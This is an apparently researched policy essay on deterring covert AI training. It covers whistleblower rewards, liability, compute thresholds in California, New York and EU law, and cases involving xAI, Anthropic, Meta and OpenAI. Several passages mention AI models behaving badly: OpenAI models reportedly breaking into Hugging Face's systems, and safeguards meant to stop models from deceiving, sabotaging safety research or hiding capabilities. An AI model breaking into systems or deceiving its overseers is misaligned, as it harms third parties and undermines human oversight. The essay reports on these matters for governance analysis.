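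Moral motives may be prominent in these accounts partly because whistleblowers like to present themselves as principled and journalists like to write about principled people. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a study of 26 people who reported pharmaceutical companies under a law that entitled them to a share of the money recovered. Those whistleblowers also named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons.

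Only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them, so the low figure for money doesn't show that rewards fail. Better evidence comes from a review of experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, though the results are mixed on whether rewards weaken moral motives. Two American financial regulators already pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty that results from their report. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, since employees would risk very well-paid careers in a small, tight-knit industry. The reward must stay below the penalty, or a firm and its employee could break the law together, report the violation and split the profit.

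When a whistleblower's reward is a share of the penalty, the reward is small if the penalty is small. For example, 20 percent of a $1 million fine is $200,000, which may be less than a few months' pay for a senior AI researcher.

There is less evidence on protection. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but two later lost it. Famous cases presumably include few people who stayed anonymous successfully, so the sample is a poor guide to how well anonymity works. The study also did not compare whistleblowers who had legal protection with those who had none. It shows how common retaliation is, which is a reason to offer protection, but it does not show how many more people would report if they were protected.

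Beri and Baker acknowledge a more basic gap in the sample, which includes people who eventually succeeded in exposing something but not those who kept quiet or whose reports had no effect. Other employees in the switchgear business besides Page must have known about the price-fixing and said nothing. Studying the people who spoke up can't show what share of those who know about a violation will report it.

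### Personal liability and fines on the firm

If executives make the decisions and shareholders pay the fines, threatening executives personally should work better than fining the firm. The experiments modestly support this. Simpson and colleagues found that threats against the individual predicted managers' intentions more strongly and consistently than threats against the company. But people who expected one kind of punishment usually expected the other, and in an analysis that included both, neither had a statistically significant effect. The meta-analyses of penalties, which covered real enforcement as well as intentions, did not find that punishing individuals works better.

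Longer prison sentences would probably add little deterrence. The managers in the 2007 experiment rated the severity of criminal charges against themselves at 9.48 out of 10, but the chance of facing them at only 3.88. Making punishment more certain could therefore increase their fear of it much more than making it harsher.

Personal liability may also deter violations partly by making it harder to trust the people who would have to help hide them. In the electrical cartel, the risk of prison had done little to prevent the conspiracy, because courts had rarely jailed anyone for price-fixing. In October 1959, however, four Ohio businessmen received jail sentences in a separate competition case. TIME reported that the news alarmed the electrical executives already under investigation, and that some of them agreed to testify in return for immunity. Liability that fell only on the company would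 not have given them this reason to turn on their colleagues and employer.

The threat of prison can push responsibility down the hierarchy. Three GE executives went to jail, but the court convicted no member of the company's top executive committee. When punishment depends on proof of knowledge, senior managers have a reason to avoid learning about violations, and the people who carry them out face most of the risk of punishment. The threat may also discourage those already involved from confessing, as the threat of fines did at Volkswagen.

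One remedy is to punish senior managers for violations they had the power to prevent, whether or not they knew about them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. Under such a rule, managers can't escape liability by not asking about violations, but judges hesitate to punish severely someone who may not have known, and the president in *Park* was fined $250.

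Another remedy is to make a named person vouch for each transaction. The Department of Justice's *United States v. General Electric Company* (1962) records a settlement that required GE, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers to submit sworn statements with their bids to government buyers, declaring that they had not colluded. GE's managers had signed the company's own antitrust statements but continued to collude. A false sworn statement is a crime in itself, and the signature shows prosecutors who made it.

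## Legal limits on AI training and the penalties attached to them

Prosecutors could charge General Electric's managers because a federal statute had banned price-fixing since 1890. No comparable statute bans training an AI model beyond a given size. The rules that AI developers face in December 2026 mostly require them to publish and report information about their models. Governments also have some power to keep a finished model away from users. No limit on training itself appears to be in force anywhere. (Copyright and privacy law restrict what material a developer may train on, but not how much computation it may use.)

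### Duties to publish and report

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first rule to impose extra duties above a threshold of training compute, and President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, argues that thresholds should be used to select models for closer scrutiny, because compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be. A developer that crosses such a threshold may keep training if it meets the extra duties.

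The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 290 days to perform that many. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. Most of the duties and all the fines apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days.

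SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish how much compute it used for training. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about the developer's compliance with its own framework, but it doesn't specifically forbid false statements about training compute.

It does make a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it has published, so if the framework committed it to halt training under some condition, carrying on would break California law. The company writes that commitment itself, however, and may change it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. (The next section covers an alleged breach of SB 53.)

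New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same duties, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

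Under one section of the RAISE Act, from January no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and a developer that has filed one may train a model of any size. Failing to file, or leaving false information uncorrected, carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

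The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models that companies place on the European market. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act counts compute more broadly than SB 53 does. According to the law review article, the European total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another model).

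The AI Act also requires developers to document the compute they used and give the Commission the figure on request. The Commission can fine a company that supplies incorrect or misleading information. Of the three laws, the AI Act comes closest to punishing concealment, because a false compute total can be an offence even though the training itself is legal.

| Law | Compute threshold | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
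|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | State Attorney General, and an office in the Department of Financial Services for filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, as adopted | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

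California and New York had both considered much larger fines. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the March amendment reduced New York's maximums from $10 million and $30 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have tied the fine to the cost of the compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The maximum would have been 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

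The Illinois legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that would require independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, and the governor announced that he would sign it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The auditors would check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, so this bill doesn't cap training either.

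### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor assess them, and have a board committee review the results. The text states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

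Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A company would owe no fine for ignoring the accord, but the ordinary law against deceiving investors would still apply if it lied to them about an audit.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026) notes in *White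 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, held its first formal meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders had warned companies that week that delays in reporting incidents would "not be tolerated". The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The accord's commitments do not limit how much a company may train, so secret training would not by itself break the accord, though an auditor with good access to the company might discover the training.

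### Powers to block a finished model

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could restrict a model without a new AI law. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for wider use. Three days later, it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees and people inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

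The order covered only foreign nationals, though news reports often describe it, somewhat inaccurately, as a federal suspension of the models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. It believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, but disputed that the reported one was serious. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

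Such an order can cost a developer far more than the fines in the state laws. A company earning $50 billion a year from the blocked models would lose about $2.5 billion in sales over those 18 days. Defying the order could also be a crime. If the order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for the Commerce Department's export controls, a wilful violation would carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

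But the order restricted only who could use two existing models, so neither Anthropic nor anyone else could have violated it by training a new, larger one.

The other known powers also concern release or use. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require some services to pass a security assessment before they open to the public, and exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which developers may show the government their most capable models before release.

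### Proposals to ban or cap training

The harshest proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Its sponsors say it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. People who violated or tried to circumvent either measure could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

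If the bill became law, covert training would clearly be an offence during the pause. The permanent ban would be harder to apply to a training run because it defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks, or being easy to modify to do so. A developer can calculate the compute for a run in advance but can't be certain what the resulting model will be capable of. An executive who violated the ban might therefore claim not to have known, and prosecutors would need evidence such as internal forecasts or test results to show otherwise.

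A numerical ceiling would leave less room for that defence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. The coalition would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners use them for. The 10²⁴ ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53. Even the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take six times that much compute to train.

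A treaty binds governments, so an AI company that exceeded the training limit would commit an offence only if its own government had written that limit into national law, which would also have to set the penalty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Any fixed compute limit also becomes less restrictive over time, because better methods get more out of the same compute. The law review article cites research estimating that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would have taken 16 times as much compute when the limit was set. To preserve the limit's original effect, a government would have to lower it repeatedly.

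In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published more gradual options for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues call their ideas tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally.

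Another of their options would limit how companies divide their compute. A developer might have to use at least 70 percent of it to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. A developer with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 for everything else, including training more capable models. If Congress enacted either the pause or the minimum shares, training that violated them would be illegal, and hiding it would make it covert training in the sense used here, even without a limit on any single run.

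The remaining two options in the post are less direct. One would restrict the use of models after training by barring companies from automating AI research with any model that finished training less than, say, nine months earlier. The other would set a maximum level of risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, and outside assessors would decide whether a company is below it. Training could breach that limit only if the assessors judged it dangerous enough, so the offence is much less definite than exceeding a published number. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best system if done well, but concede that it is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

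### Published compute accounts

A rule about shares of compute needs reliable figures on how companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips perform, including who started it, when it ran and which model or data it used. The company would add up the chip-hours and sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety work and research that makes models more capable. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their illustration of a company today, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute and serving customers takes 19 percent.

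These accounts would not by themselves limit anything. A company could devote nearly all its chips to a giant training run and comply fully by reporting it. The offence would be a false report, and its seriousness would depend on where the report appeared. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the framework that SB 53 already requires, where a false statement about compliance can cost $1 million. They want the accounts moved as soon as possible to documents that carry "real liability", such as a company's financial disclosures.

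That move would make the penalties much heavier. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a person who wilfully makes a materially false statement in a required filing can face up to 20 years in prison, and a company can face a fine of up to $25 million. Chief executives of listed companies also have to certify their financial reports personally. As in the settlement with the electrical manufacturers, a signature would give prosecutors a named person to hold responsible. Dean and Larsen expect this would lead chief executives and boards to check the numbers much more carefully.

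### Limits based on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on how well their models predict text. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and its loss is the average error of the model's next-token predictions. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came i-th in a test text of N tokens, then

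loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4, roughly as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At 50 percent, the perplexity is 2. A lower perplexity is better, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity for every developer's models.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, quote Pachocki as suggesting "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which would hold until researchers reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike a compute ceiling, a perplexity limit would not loosen as pretraining methods improved, because it applies to the result of training. But a developer can only forecast perplexity before a run begins, and has to measure it during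 training.

Pachocki named several difficulties, including that figures are hard to compare between companies and that models also improve after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common test text. They support the idea but prefer other ways of slowing development. They also note that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance.

As proposed, the limit is a commitment among developers. A company that secretly went below it would break its word to its competitors and the public, but would not violate any regulation unless a government had made the limit law.

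### Penalties against the value of a developer

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The table compares that value with the penalties a company could face. The European fine is based on an assumed annual revenue of $50 billion, and the SB 1047 penalty on an assumed training run cost of $1 billion.

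| Law or proposal | Maximum penalty for the company | Share of $1.75 trillion | Is exceeding a training limit an offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.00006% | No |
| RAISE Act | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.0002% | No |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 0.09% | No |
| White House accord | None | 0% | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $300 million for a repeat violation | 0.02% | No |
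| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Dissolution | Up to 100% | Yes |
| Draft treaty | Left to national law | Not set | Yes, once in national law |
| Pause or minimum compute shares | Left to the eventual law | Not set | Yes, if enacted |
| Compute accounts in securities filings | $25 million | 0.001% | No, but a false account is |
| Perplexity limits | None | 0% | Only if a government adopts them |

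By Becker's condition, a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than $1 million to a company, even if the company was certain to pay it. Counting more violations would add little deterrence, because a thousand of them under SB 53 would cost $1 billion, or about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value. The European fine is the only one in force that grows with the company. For it to reach even 1 percent of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would need annual revenue of more than $580 billion.

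A company of this size is therefore far from judgment-proof under existing AI laws, since it could pay any of these fines many times over. The fines are small because of the maximums legislators set. A smaller developer could be judgment-proof under the European law, where the €15 million alternative applies to companies with turnover below €500 million and might exceed a start-up's assets.

Dissolution is the largest penalty a government can impose on a company, but shareholders would not necessarily lose everything. The company's chips, buildings and customer contracts could still be sold, and unless the government confiscated the proceeds, whatever remained after debts would normally go to shareholders. The prison term in the Sanders and Casar bill has no such offset, and it would apply to the people who had decided to train.

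## How AI developers have treated rules that already bind them

No AI developer has yet been subject to a legal limit on training, so the closest evidence is how these companies treat the rules they already face. The best-documented disputes concern air permits for xAI's power plants, pirated books that Anthropic and Meta used for training, and a safety commitment that California's SB 53 made binding on OpenAI. None of these cases closely resembles covert training, but they show what people at AI companies did when following a rule would have meant a worse model or a slower launch, and whom they told.

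### xAI's gas turbines

xAI, which became part of Elon Musk's SpaceX in early 2026, trains its chatbot Grok in data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not supply enough electricity on the company's schedule, so it brought in gas turbines mounted on trailers. At its first data centre, which opened in 2024, it ran as many as 35 turbines without air permits, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*. (Earthjustice is a law group that represents the NAACP, a civil rights organization, against the company.) County officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, although the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long held that such machines do, as ABC 17 News reported. The county permitted 15 of them in July 2025. xAI removed the others after the NAACP's lawyers threatened to sue.

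For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) and NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reconstruct the events from public records. On 25 July 2025, xAI's vice president of operations told Mississippi's environmental regulator about the plan. Four days later, the regulator replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt from permits. It called them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months.

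The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a plant that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Under the permit, the owner must install the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources, which normally means cars, trains and other machines that pollute while moving, but not temporary sources. Federal standards for turbines treat one as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle so it can be moved later.

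The number of turbines grew quickly. The table combines figures from the NAACP's court papers with later figures from *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney).

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2025 | 3 | xAI's consultant |
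| 31 October 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs |
| 3 January 2026 | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | Satellite photograph |
| Mid-July 2026 | 59 | Emails to the state regulator |
| End of July 2026 | 69 | State regulator |

xAI had asked the regulator before it built anything and had the answer in writing, which counts against calling this a deliberate violation. That defence became weaker on 15 January 2026, when the EPA restated that such turbines need permits. Thermal images in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* showed 15 of them running at Southaven after the announcement. The NAACP's lawyers gave notice of a lawsuit in February and filed it on 14 April. According to the state regulator, xAI added 19 more turbines between 25 March and 2 May, as Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* reported. The state's exemption still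 stood, so people at xAI may have believed their reading was right, but by then they can't have thought that nobody disputed it.

xAI kept the state informed about the turbines through its consultant, who emailed the regulator running totals and plans throughout the autumn of 2025. The public learned much less. Black fabric covers the fence around the site, and the regulator counted 69 turbines, more than double the number xAI had previously acknowledged, according to Gaffney. Even if a court finds a violation, it would not be covert in the sense used here, because the regulator knew about the turbines.

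xAI could make a great deal of money by not waiting for a permit. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of power. The first 27 turbines could generate 495 megawatts, enough to support revenue of about $5 billion to $6 billion a year. The maximum civil penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total would still be about $1.2 billion a year. Revenue isn't profit, and obeying the rule would have delayed the revenue rather than eliminated it. xAI's subsidiary applied in August 2025 for a permit to run a different set of turbines at the site, with better pollution controls, and received it in March 2026. The delay would therefore have been nearly seven months plus construction time. An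 order to shut down the turbines, which the NAACP requested in May, would have threatened xAI far more than the fine.

The Department of Justice then sided with xAI, asking the court in June to dismiss the case. It argued that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. It also argued that the EPA had used its discretion to reject the NAACP's legal theory, according to Greenberg Traurig. A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The official also said that the armed forces would suffer if anything hindered xAI from improving Grok, as Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported. This matters for deterrence because p in Becker's condition depends on whether anyone is willing to enforce the rule. A developer whose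 models the military uses has some reason to expect leniency, at least while the government wants those models to keep improving.

On 19 October the court ruled that the Department of Justice had no right to end the lawsuit, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She agreed that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but said that this did not bind the court, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She read the rules to mean that the turbines are not mobile sources, which removes xAI's main argument. However, the ruling allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether xAI had broken the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out.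 In late November, the plaintiffs' page about the case, Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, still listed the 30 October ruling as the latest development.

xAI has kept its data centre running, so if it does eventually pay a penalty, it will already have had the electricity when it most needed it. In July it agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The state had made the exemption "contingent" on a 12-month limit, but it let 13 of the turbines run past that limit (News From The States, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). xAI had shut off 11 by the end of August (SuperTalk Mississippi, 2026, *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center*). By 1 December Colossus 2 was drawing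 power from the grid (Focal News, 2026, *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid*).

### Pirated books

The turbine case has produced few records of what people at xAI privately thought. Lawsuits by authors have revealed more about Anthropic and Meta, both of which downloaded millions of books from pirate websites.

Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books, according to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, downloaded nearly 200,000 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another pirate library. Alsup wrote that Mann and the company knew the books were pirated. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called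 a "legal/practice/business slog".

Staff later became less keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons, but the company kept the files. In February 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and began spending many millions of dollars on printed books, which it cut up and scanned. The authors sued that August, so the lawsuit can't have prompted the change.

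Engineers at Meta had doubts, but approval came from much higher up. In April 2023, one engineer wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right", according to documents the court unsealed in *Kadrey v. Meta*. (Torrenting means downloading a file in pieces from many other users' computers.) A later memo said the AI team had approval to use LibGen for the model Llama 3 after an escalation to "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg. Meta had also considered paying publishers for licences, and employees had discussed spending up to $100 million.

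According to one Meta document, LibGen was essential for matching the best models' test scores, and OpenAI and the French company Mistral were rumored to be using it already. This matches the two-firm game, in which a company gains more from breaking a rule if it believes its competitors are breaking it too. No outside body could have told Meta whether the rumor was true, so Meta may have been responding to pressure that didn't exist.

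Meta's staff also planned not to disclose that they had used LibGen. They warned that press coverage about "a dataset we know to be pirated" could weaken the company's position in negotiations with regulators. A researcher described avoiding Facebook's own servers so that nobody could trace the downloads to the company. Staff were thinking about what regulators might find out, although Meta wasn't evading an inspection, since it owed no regulator a report on its training data.

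Copyright law forbids copying a book without permission unless an exception applies, in this case fair use, which depends on factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. When the companies downloaded the books, no court had decided whether training an AI model was fair use. Judge Alsup held in June 2025 that it was, and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought. But he treated acquiring the books as a separate act from training, and held that fair use did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic had put in its permanent library.

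Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal court, also ruled for the developer, Meta, on training, mainly because the 13 authors who sued had not offered adequate evidence that it harmed their sales. He thought training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many other circumstances. Unlike Alsup, he judged the downloading together with the training it served. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to other users while torrenting. Since the two judges disagreed about how to treat the downloads, a developer's lawyers might have defended them in good faith. The messages about feeling uneasy and avoiding detection are harder to reconcile with confidence in that defence.

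Anthropic settled in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. A jury can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion, more than the $61.5 billion at which investors had valued the company that March. Copyright penalties can reach such sums because they apply to each work, whereas an illegal training run might count as a single violation.

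Even so, the threat did not stop the downloads. In 2021 Anthropic was a start-up that had just raised $124 million. A court could not have taken billions from it, which made it judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. It switched to buying books after it had become much richer. This fits both the view that a firm takes liability more seriously when it has more to lose and Shleifer's suggestion that firms with money to spare can afford to behave better. Anthropic's records don't show which mattered more. The purchases show that a developer could get its books lawfully without waiting for its rivals to do the same, at least once it could pay for them.

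Copyright is a private right that authors enforce by suing, so infringing it differs from deceiving a regulator. No inspector had told either company to stop, and the fair-use question was open. The book cases are therefore weak evidence that a developer would defy a clear limit on training. They are better evidence about an earlier step, when nobody outside the companies could check what they were doing. People at both companies went ahead with material they knew was pirated, and senior people approved it or did it themselves.

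### GPT-5.3-Codex and SB 53

The third dispute concerns OpenAI's own safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. When a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, the framework calls for special safeguards meant to stop it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

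OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs together with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. But OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

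The factual part of OpenAI's defence is also hard to check. The company says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project argues that these can't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. When a limit depends on such a measurement, a company can decide that it has complied through its interpretation of either the limit's wording or the test results.

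OpenAI was under commercial pressure because it was trying to regain the lead in AI coding. It is not known whether anyone there thought the release broke the framework. The company published both the "high" rating and its reason for omitting the safeguards, so it did not conceal the facts behind the complaint. SB 53 also allowed it to amend the framework before the release and explain why. Its failure to use such an easy lawful option looks more like an oversight, or confidence in its own reading, than a plan to break the law. But Thiokol's engineers were also confident when they reinterpreted their limit on O-ring erosion, and a company that clarifies a rule just when the rule becomes inconvenient deserves some suspicion.

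California's Attorney General could ask a court to settle the question. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the model appears to have become public since. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a ruling would matter to OpenAI mainly for its reputation and as a precedent. Until a court rules, other developers have little basis for estimating how strictly the state will interpret their frameworks.

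### Pauses and calls for stricter rules

AI companies have also held back when no law required it. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold in the company's safety framework, meaning the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company said the extra security for training and testing models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of compute.

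This pause is better evidence of restraint than a promise would be, because the race model predicts that a developer will avoid delay. How much better depends on details that only OpenAI knows, including how much work stopped and for how long. Its models had also just attacked another company, so carrying on unchanged would have been risky for OpenAI itself. A developer can pause over such a danger and still resent a legal limit it considers pointless, as Kagan and Scholz's political citizens do.

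On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the state to require stricter cybersecurity throughout development and make developers monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" around established companies, because start-ups would find the staff and technology harder to afford. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it warned the governor that early-stage teams often can't absorb costs that large firms can.

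OpenAI asked for a rule requiring developers to monitor their models. Kimura thought the rules might protect OpenAI's position and still be necessary, and the request is consistent with either motive. A company that planned to train in secret would seem to have little reason to invite more scrutiny of training, but it might still support this rule, because a developer that monitors its own training runs still decides what outsiders learn about them.

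On the weekend of September 12, the leaders of several companies went further. Amodei published an essay calling for measures to pace AI development, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed a potential pause. Share prices around the world dipped the following Monday, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). Critics quickly questioned the companies' motives. The White House adviser David Sacks had repeatedly described such proposals as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He and the investor Bill Gurley pointed out that a slowdown negotiated by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, accepted that Amodei was sincere but noted that his proposals would benefit Anthropic's business in the long run. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and Olson describes a tension between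 its warnings of catastrophe and its pitch to investors.

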